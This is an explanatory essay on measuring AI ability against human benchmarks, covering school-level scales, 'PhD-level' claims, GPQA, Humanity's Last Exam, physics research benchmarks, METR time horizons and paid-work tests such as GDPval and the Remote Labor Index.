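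The study may understate how well a whole school scale would fit, because questions within one grade differ less in difficulty than questions from different grades, which makes any correlation smaller. But the researchers had adjusted each model's confidence to match the same pupils' answers as closely as possible, which favoured the models. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and are well behind today's best. Size made no clear difference to the correlations, though, so better models might not follow the pupils' curves more closely.

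### The case against human tests, and a reply

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. They argue that the designers of a human test choose its questions and decide what each score means by studying a particular population, which is why people don't give the SAT to small children.

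They object that the questions may relate differently to the ability in models than in people, and that the ability itself may not exist in models in the form the test's designers had in mind. Either would make it unsafe to predict how a model will do on other tasks from how people with the same score do. They also doubt that a benchmark works the same way for different models. MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law can therefore raise its average considerably without making it generally more intelligent.

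However, models that fail an invariance test may still have the ability being tested. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites a study of values in which researchers analysed models' free writing instead of questionnaire answers. The results largely reproduced the structure found in people, so the questionnaire method may have been at fault. *GYROval* adds that the standard is hard to meet even for people, since a widely used survey index of values fails it when researchers compare countries.

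A stronger reply is that many uses of exams don't need invariance. A school can try a model on eighth-grade homework without a theory of what produces the answers, just as a hospital can try one on sample notes. Invariance is needed when someone infers an ability from the answers and compares it with a pupil's. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights, and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to saying that a model has the mind of a college student, but hardly an objection to saying that it passed the exam.

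*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends keeping the methods of human testing, rechecking the assumptions behind each test, and adding new tests for abilities specific to AI. This middle position seems right for school levels, because parents and employers need some human reference to see how a model compares with the people they know, and new tests alone would not provide one.

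### Success by years of schooling in everyday use

Records of real use offer a check that doesn't depend on exams. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025, mostly with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude estimate the years of schooling needed to understand each user's request and judge whether the conversation succeeded, then grouped the conversations by type of work task.

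Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that required less than a high-school education, such as answering basic questions about products. It succeeded at 66% of college-level tasks, such as developing a plan for an analysis.

A high-school student would manage most tasks below their level and progressively fewer above it, so we could place their level where success falls steeply. Claude's results show no steep fall. If we put the first group at 11 years of schooling and the second at 16, Claude's success rate fell by 0.8 percentage points per year. At that rate, it would reach 50% only at 36 years of schooling, well beyond the end of university.

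However, the flat line is weaker evidence than it looks because of how Appel and colleagues measured both quantities. A request can be easy to understand but hard to carry out, such as "write a novel that people will want to read", which a ten-year-old can understand. Conversely, a reader needs a degree to understand a paragraph of legal jargon, but a model can shorten it with little effort. If the measure groups hard tasks with easy ones, the groups become more alike and the line flatter.

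Claude also rated both the schooling and the success. If it missed its own mistakes on advanced work, the true success rate at college level would be lower than 66%. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with a person's on a small set of conversations and described Claude's as right in direction but not exact. The schooling estimates did rise with the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree. Other models have struggled with the related task of judging how hard questions are. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), the best agreement between a model's ratings and the real difficulty of reading and writing questions was 0.578, where 1 is perfect, and the newer GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

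Users also choose tasks that they are more confident will work, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some weaknesses may therefore be missing from the data, as with the ChatGPT records. An exam avoids this problem because candidates can't pick the questions.

In the same data, success differs more between some kinds of task than between school levels. Claude succeeded at 78% of requests for help with managing personal life, which needed 9.1 years of schooling on average, but at only 61% of requests about software, which needed 13.8. Success hardly falls with schooling overall, so this 17-point gap suggests that the kind of task matters more than its school level.

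In its March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. After the researchers controlled for task, model, language and country, the difference was still about 4 points, the same as the gap between tasks below high-school level and tasks at college level. Experienced users may have learned to ask better questions, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

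In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) more accurately describes the schooling measure as the reading level of the text. Requests that led to academic papers needed more than 16 years of education on average, and 15% of those conversations were at PhD level or above, defined as 20 years or more. Requests for recipes needed fewer than 10 years. These figures describe how people write to Claude rather than what Claude can do, and the main text includes no new success rates by schooling to replace the 70% and 66%.

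A firmer test of the scale would use a fixed set of tasks from each stage of school and college, including the everyday abilities that exams leave out. Researchers would give the same tasks to pupils, students and models, and markers would grade all the answers without knowing which came from a model. If a model's success rate fell steeply at some stage, as a student's does, that stage would be an informative description of the model's ability.

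## What "PhD-level" claims and what the evidence shows

Universities award a doctorate for an original contribution to knowledge, usually a small one in a narrow field. The student writes a thesis and defends it before examiners who know the subject. The degree is not evidence of ability in other fields. For example, a chemist with a doctorate may know less history than a good high-school student.

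*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical physics as building theories of the world, asking the right questions of them, and turning those questions into concrete calculations. A physicist has a problem with a checkable answer only after doing all this. Exams test only this late stage, because whoever wrote them has already chosen the problems.

### Proposed tests of the phrase

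Sam Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert but did not say how to test the claim. A month later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a test in *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity. A system passes if it can understand a well-presented research paper or talk in its field. Many doctoral programmes test this with an oral exam, in which candidates answer questions about a list of papers they received beforehand.

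Fortnow tried the test on GPT-5 with two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't, so a reader has to work out how both can be right. Fortnow thought GPT-5 would probably have passed, although its answers were a little more technical than he wanted. Readers of the blog pointed out that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes the two easier to reconcile. They also noted that an oral exam works well for people because people can't remember much material without understanding it, which may not be true of a language model.

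Another reader suggested that a PhD-level system is one that can write a thesis under direction. A supervisor would give it a paper and ask for a more general result. The system would ask the questions a bright student might ask, then write a new paper good enough for a respectable journal. Fortnow accepted that a doctorate requires significant original research, and wrote in September 2025 that language models mostly hadn't reached that level yet.

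Claus Wilke, a biologist quoted by FlowingData, thinks a doctorate takes tenacity more than exceptional intelligence. Models can keep working as long as someone pays for the tokens, but in his view they lacked the ability to reason and reflect, to keep correcting their understanding of a topic over time, and to handle situations that few people have encountered or written about.

Fortnow's test is easy to run, but a system could pass it without producing anything new. Wilke's test is closer to what the degree certifies, but it is much harder to turn into a benchmark, because a strange situation is no longer new once a tester has written it down with its correct answer. Unpublished and unsolved problems come closest to Wilke's test. Most claims that a model is PhD-level have instead cited GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

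### How GPQA works

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023. The letters stand for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, and "Google-proof" means that searching the web helps very little. Each question went through four steps:

1. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry, who had a doctorate or was working towards one, wrote a question with four options and explained the answer.
2. Another expert in the same field answered it and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it.
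3. A further expert in the field answered the revised question.
4. Three skilled people from other fields tried it, with unrestricted access to the web.

The experts got 65% of GPQA questions right, or 74% if we leave out mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards, according to labindex, a directory of benchmarks. The people from other fields, who were specialists in their own subjects, got 34%. Since guessing earns 25%, they covered only 12% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 53% for the experts. A doctorate in a different science is therefore little help on GPQA.

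AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes it as the questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection removes many questions with doubtful answers, but it also makes the experts' scores higher, and the non-experts' scores lower, than they would be on new questions.

The size of a model's lead therefore depends on which expert score we use. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%.

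| Expert score | Where it comes from | GPT-6 Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA as a whole | 31 points |
| 69.7% | Experts tested on the Diamond questions | 27 points |
| 81.3% | The original experts, on the Diamond questions | 15 points |

Artificial Analysis prints the 65% next to its Diamond results, which makes the lead look twice as large as it does against the 81.3%. The 69.7% appears to come from doctorate holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024. If so, it is the fairest of the three, because those experts had no part in choosing the questions. (If the original experts had answered every Diamond question correctly, their score would be 100%, so the selection must have allowed some exceptions.)

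The model is ahead whichever score we use, but GPQA Diamond is now saturated. With 198 questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 points at this level, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, scored 95.3%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models for its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard because the benchmark is saturated. Some questions may also be invalid. Labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 8%, or 16 questions, while GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the answer key on only about seven.

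### How Humanity's Last Exam works

The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because models were already scoring near the maximum on older academic tests. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Some questions need long reasoning and others need very specific knowledge, such as how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

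Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met this standard. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored and improved them, and the organisers and the best reviewers chose the final set, which has 2,500 public questions.

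The models used as the filter scored very low on the finished exam: GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call these scores "partially by design", but also present them as evidence of a significant gap between models and experts.

Filtered scores can't measure that gap, because filtering can create a gap by itself. Suppose a model and a group of experts can each answer 80% of 1,000 questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we keep only the 200 questions that the model missed, the model scores 0% and the experts still score about 80%, even though they did equally well on the full set. Keeping only the questions that the experts missed would produce the same gap in the model's favour.

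In the real exam, at least one model must have been right in more than four-fifths of the 70,000 attempts. That share is far above 3%, though it isn't a fair estimate of the models' ability either, because contributors made several attempts at some questions and may have started with easy ones. The filter also affected models outside the panel, presumably because models of that generation had similar weaknesses. Grok 2, for example, scored 3.0%.

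The same problem affects a second result, that the models were usually confident in their wrong answers. Their stated confidence typically differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Even a model that judges its own chances perfectly is wrong on a tenth of the questions where it is 90% sure. A filter that keeps only wrong answers selects those cases, so some of the overconfidence also comes from the filter.

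### Disputed answers and current scores

Experts dispute some of the exam's official answers. Reviewers didn't have to check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so the organisers later invited the public to report errors and paid for audits. In the last general audit, which covered 300 questions, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. For biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, well below the 29% that FutureHouse found for chemistry and biology.

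Phan and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the number of reviewers. If one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, their own estimate rises from 18% to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's result given its margin of error. They argue for several reviewers because a single one can miss something decisive, such as a decades-old paper. This is reasonable, but their procedure also let the question's author, who has an interest in keeping the question, reply to objections. The true error rate could be higher or lower than 18%.

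If the critics were right about every disputed answer, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score only about 85%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that human experts get around 90% in their own fields. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a best score of 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer versions. This score is more informative than the 2.7% of early 2025, because the filter used different models, long before Claude Fable 5 came out. Artificial Analysis now also runs HLE-Diamond, a corrected and updated set of 1,000 questions.

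Phan and colleagues claim less for a high score than some companies do when they launch products. In their view, it would show expert-level performance on questions with a checkable answer, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently. They excluded questions that ask for a proof, an explanation or a new theory, because a program can't grade the answers reliably.

### From a GPQA score to "PhD-level"

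The argument from GPQA to the label needs four premises:

1. The model answers more of the questions correctly than doctorate holders did.
2. It can solve questions of this kind, and has not simply seen these ones before.
3. The questions are a fair sample of what doctorate holders know and can work out.
4. Whoever answers them as well as a doctorate holder can also do the rest of what a doctorate certifies.

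If all four are true, the model is at PhD level. The higher score is certain. It is harder to tell whether the model has seen the questions, because they have been public for three years. But frontier models also do very well on unpublished physics problems, so contamination probably doesn't explain much of their lead.

The sample covers three sciences and no history, law or engineering, so it is too narrow to support a claim about every subject. But it is broader than necessary for a claim about any one doctorate. A model that beats chemists at chemistry and physicists at physics has shown a wider range than any doctorate holder in the study had to.

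The argument fails at the step from answering questions to everything else a doctorate certifies. In Michael Kane's chain of inferences, this is the step from performance on a test to performance outside it. The connection is weak even in people. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2019 study of physics students in the United States, which concluded that the usual admissions criteria fail to predict who completes a doctorate. Any connection would be harder to detect among these students because they had all been good enough to get in. Even so, their supervisors had to wait years to find out who could do research. The way to find out whether a model can do research is to test it on research.

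### Fifty unpublished physics problems

In TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues gave AI agents 50 problems from current theoretical physics. They asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of whose answers could be checked but not guessed or looked up. Many experts adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers so that it needed a new answer. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, TheoPhysEval kept problems that models could solve.

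One problem concerns the Page time, a turning point in theories of how information escapes from a black hole. The solver has to find a paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions, rewrite its equations for four, and solve them numerically, taking care near points where the calculation can break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. The researchers estimate that before AI agents, only a few other experts could have solved the problem, and they would have needed several days.

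Each agent attempted all the problems once with web search and once without. They could write and run code both times.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Because this was a single run, its true success rate could be somewhat lower than 98%, but an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score 49 or better only about 3% of the time. Several of its answers at first looked wrong, but when the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the corrected solutions agreed with the model's. The one problem it missed gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved that problem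 either.

Web search made little difference, although many problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. They warn that some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a few answers could have leaked.

These results show that two models can have similar GPQA scores but differ widely on research problems. Calling both PhD-level because of those scores would hide the difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond but solved 15 fewer of the 50 physics problems. On the Page time problem, Gemini copied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, a mistake the researchers think an expert would have noticed.

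Chandra and colleagues compare the problems to those that supervisors give graduate students starting research. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that the solver extends a known result with known methods. The answers are new, and some might be publishable, but none required a new theory or much originality. GPT-6 Astra is clearly past the level of a new doctoral student on such calculations, and the researchers think some models may already be better at them than the best human physicists.

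### Whole research projects

*FrontierPhysics*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests agents on whole research projects rather than on calculations alone. Its 56 tasks are based on the research of the 42 physicists who wrote them. In each task, the agent reviews the literature, makes a plan, carries out the research and writes a paper. To pass, it has to satisfy every automatic check and every essential requirement that the experts set. *FrontierPhysics* reports results for 22 models in 26 configurations, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 runs, or 27%.

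This is far below 98%, but the two benchmarks set different tasks, and a paper with one serious flaw fails completely. We would also need to know how other physicists do on the same tasks, since a doctorate holder from a neighbouring speciality might fail most of them. The reasons for failure are more informative than the rate. Reviewers found that the main weaknesses in the best agents' work were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition rather than missing knowledge, whereas GPQA mostly tests what these agents are already good at.

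*PHYRD* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It asks models to derive the results of published physics papers and then work out what changes under different theoretical conditions. The remaining failures include missing arguments and errors in the structure of the theory, as well as algebra mistakes. A final number can be right even when the argument for it has a gap that an examiner would ask about.

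Agents also seem to do better with a supervisor. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist describes how all the frontier models of the time failed badly when asked to produce a complete physics paper from a single prompt. The physicist then coached Claude using only text instructions, like those for a talented second-year graduate student. Such results will probably date quickly. A year before TheoPhysEval, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.1% on CritPt, a set of unpublished physics problems at the level of a graduate student starting an independent project.

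### An open problem in mathematics

Mathematics provides stronger evidence of originality, because models have answered questions that no person could. One was whether every group is sofic, which mathematicians had not known for more than two decades. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be done one after another and undone by operations in the same collection. It is sofic, roughly, if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as we like.

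GPT-6 Astra constructed a mathematical counterexample, one of ten advances described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. The model also translated every proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step, and people worked with it to prepare the papers. Most doctorates in mathematics are awarded for much less than this result.

The result also meets Wilke's hardest condition, because no one had found a non-sofic group before, so no earlier text could have described one. It answers Fortnow's 2025 remark too, at least for mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* gives other important open problems that AI agents have solved, including one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems.

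It is harder to tell from ten successes how often the model would succeed on a problem a student chose. To estimate that, we would need to know how many problems it attempted. Failed attempts did little harm here, because Lean rejects wrong proofs. The question about sofic groups was also already famous, so the model didn't have to identify it as worth asking.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, praised the results but warned against generalising from them. Mathematics gives clear feedback on what is right and wrong, and a developer can generate endless practice problems, but cancer research offers neither. The mathematics is still original, but this difference is a good reason not to assume that a model that solves open problems in algebra could also complete a doctorate in biology.

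### Research tasks of two to four hours

OpenAI has tested agents on its researchers' ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

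These are real tasks rather than exam questions, so they are better evidence about research than GPQA. But researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. If they kept back the tasks they expected agents to fail, the success rate on all their work would be lower than 46%. If they handed over harder tasks in October than in March, the agents improved by more than the doubling suggests.

A task of two to four hours is also a very small part of a doctorate. If an agent had a 46% chance of succeeding at each task, independent of the others, and nobody corrected its mistakes, it would complete ten tasks in a row about once in 2,400 attempts. It could still be very useful to a researcher who checks each result, as a supervisor checks a student's.

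The failures don't show that agents are below PhD level either. Most people with doctorates couldn't write the software that serves a large language model, because their degrees are in other fields. Separate rates for each kind of work, such as 25% on this one and 79% on another, describe the agents better than a single level could.

### Where the label fits badly

For some work, "PhD-level" understates what frontier models can do. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, which range from fluid flow to quantum gravity. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one. A doctorate certifies depth in one narrow field, so the label doesn't reflect the model's breadth, speed or price. A company that needed a hundred unrelated calculations would get more from the model than from any one physicist.

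The "PhD-level" label overstates the ability of frontier models when it leads someone to hand over a whole research project and expect a model to finish it unsupervised. It also leads people to expect basic skills that, as Humanity's First Exam showed, these models still don't apply consistently. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes the term "strange intelligence" for combining superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field.

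Most of the good evidence also comes from subjects with checkable answers. We can infer very little from it about whether a model could earn a doctorate in history or anthropology, where the contribution may be an interpretation, or in a science where the student spends three years getting an experiment to work.

Even in physics, researchers have hardly begun to measure some of the skills that a doctorate requires, such as choosing a problem, changing direction when stuck, and persisting for several years. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. A good researcher who gets stuck looks for an easier problem that is still worth solving, but in the team's experience agents are not good at this. The team presents both points as impressions that it can't quantify, and other physicists may have had different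 experiences. Researchers could test the choice of problems by having experts rate proposals from students and models without knowing who wrote them. Persistence is much harder to test, because the model would be obsolete before a study lasting several years ended.

Universities may soon have to look for the same skills in people. Chandra and colleagues think supervisors should now give new students problems like theirs only as practice, rather than as research projects, because an agent can solve them. A correct and original calculation used to be good evidence that a student was learning to do research. Examiners will now need to pay more attention to why the student chose the problem and whether they can defend the argument.

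## Measuring by time, paid work and defined levels

OpenAI reports its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, which describes what they can do without reference to a degree. Other measures avoid school levels more systematically. Some rank tasks by how long they take people, some use work that employers and clients pay for, and some define levels of ability in words or percentiles. The same validity questions apply to all of them as to an exam.

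### Timing tasks on skilled people

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure based on time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They found it in four steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A task at the long end, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.
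2. They paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task's length is ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. They ran each model about eight times on every task, and a program marked each run as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve to each model's results and read off the task length at which it crosses 50%.

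The curve is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. The chance falls to 35% on a 4-hour task and 14% on a 16-hour task. It is 80% on a task of about 24 minutes, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

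Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

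### How long the horizons have become

These estimates come from several versions of METR's tasks and methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
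| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and since then it has grown faster. The last two values come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later the longest measured horizon was already halfway to 24 hours.

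Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its enlarged set and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

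METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some abilities but are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

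This gap may come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs results that can be checked, and a program checked the answers to every task in METR's original set. The original time horizons therefore measure performance on the kind of work where training is most effective.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for a model

The time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose fairly steadily at most task lengths, but hardly at all for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

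A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Several well-known models had horizons in the flat range, and for some of them the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval. Difficulty may not rise steadily with length among tasks of several weeks either.

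Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be better evidence of how much models have improved than of how long a task they can complete.

The link between time and difficulty also weakens outside software. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and another group found the same on a broad range of paid work, as Nguyen and Fithian report. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR (2026)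 attributes this to poor perception, and estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within software, the result depends on which people the researchers time. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real repairs to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make these repairs than the people who maintained the code, and the agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore treats a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours.

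These errors mostly shift every horizon in the same direction, so they affect the trend less than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different machine-learning tasks, likewise finds a doubling time of about five months but gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's estimate.

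The 50% horizon may also be the wrong measure for deciding what to delegate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its chance of success is then 0.5^(t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. This makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could decide the result.

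### Three time horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic also estimated time horizons from its November 2025 usage records, which came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's tests gave that model a horizon of about 2 hours. In Anthropic's records, the success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours in business use, where customers' software sends requests to Claude, and for tasks of about 19 hours in the chat application.

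Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. One is that people in a chat can split a long job into steps and correct Claude as it goes. If a job has eight steps and a model working alone has a 92% chance of getting each one right, it completes the job 0.92⁸ = 51% of the time. If a user notices every failed step and the same model tries it once more, with the same independent chance of success, each step succeeds 99.4% of the time and the whole job 95% of the time.

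The other reason is that people bring Claude tasks they expect it to do successfully. For example, if Claude could do 20 of 100 tasks that would each take a person ten hours, a test of all 100 would give a success rate of 20%. If users brought 15 of the tasks it could do and 15 of those it couldn't, the recorded success rate would be 50%. Business users can select tasks too, but their software often sends requests with no one there to correct the answers, which may explain why their figure is closer to METR's.

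METR and Anthropic also measured time and success differently. METR timed people on most of its tasks and marked results with a program, while Anthropic had Claude estimate how long a person would need and whether the conversation succeeded. Anthropic then fitted a straight line to the success rates, and a small error in the slope of such a line can move the point where it crosses 50% by many hours. The 19-hour figure is therefore only a rough estimate for people and Claude working together on tasks the people chose.

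Other records of real work show shorter time horizons than METR's method would predict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's trend using the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

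This is a good reason not to apply a software horizon to research projects, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements were wrong. The extrapolated values are estimates for models beyond the range that METR's older tasks could measure. The laboratories' tasks are also messier, and the laboratories' staff know the projects well. If the laboratories counted the hours their staff need, the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between maintainers' and contractors' times could account for much of the gap.

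### Deliverables, projects and professional workflows

Tests that use paid work come closer to measuring what an employer wants to know, but their results range from success on most tasks to failure on almost all.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on single pieces of professional work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the United States economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be as good as the expert's or better.

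The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and today's models are stronger. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the experts would score above 50%. For example, if graders call a tie in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, the model scores 60%.

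*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the work a freelancer was paid for. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, and the best agent in the original study succeeded on 2.5% of them. In April 2026, AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026).

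Researchers at Berkeley launched Agents' Last Exam in June 2026 to test AI agents on professional workflows with checkable results. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, developed with help from over 250 industry experts. The fields follow the US government's classification of occupations and leave out physical work. On the hardest tier, agents fully passed fewer than 1% of tasks on average. That average covers many combinations of models and software, so the best combination may have done better. The results also predate the GPT-6 models.

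### Why the scores are so far apart

A model could get all three results without any change in its ability. One reason is that errors add up over a project, as they do over the steps of a long task. If a model gets each file right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete only 28% (0.9¹²) of projects that need 12 files.

The graders also apply different standards. A GDPval grader who sees two flawed reports picks the less flawed one, so the model can win with a report that no client would use. Remote Labor Index graders judge whether a client would accept the work, and a client would reject an animated advertisement if the last scene were missing, however good the others were. In the GDPval study, two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time. Agreement means less on the Remote Labor Index because nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted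 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

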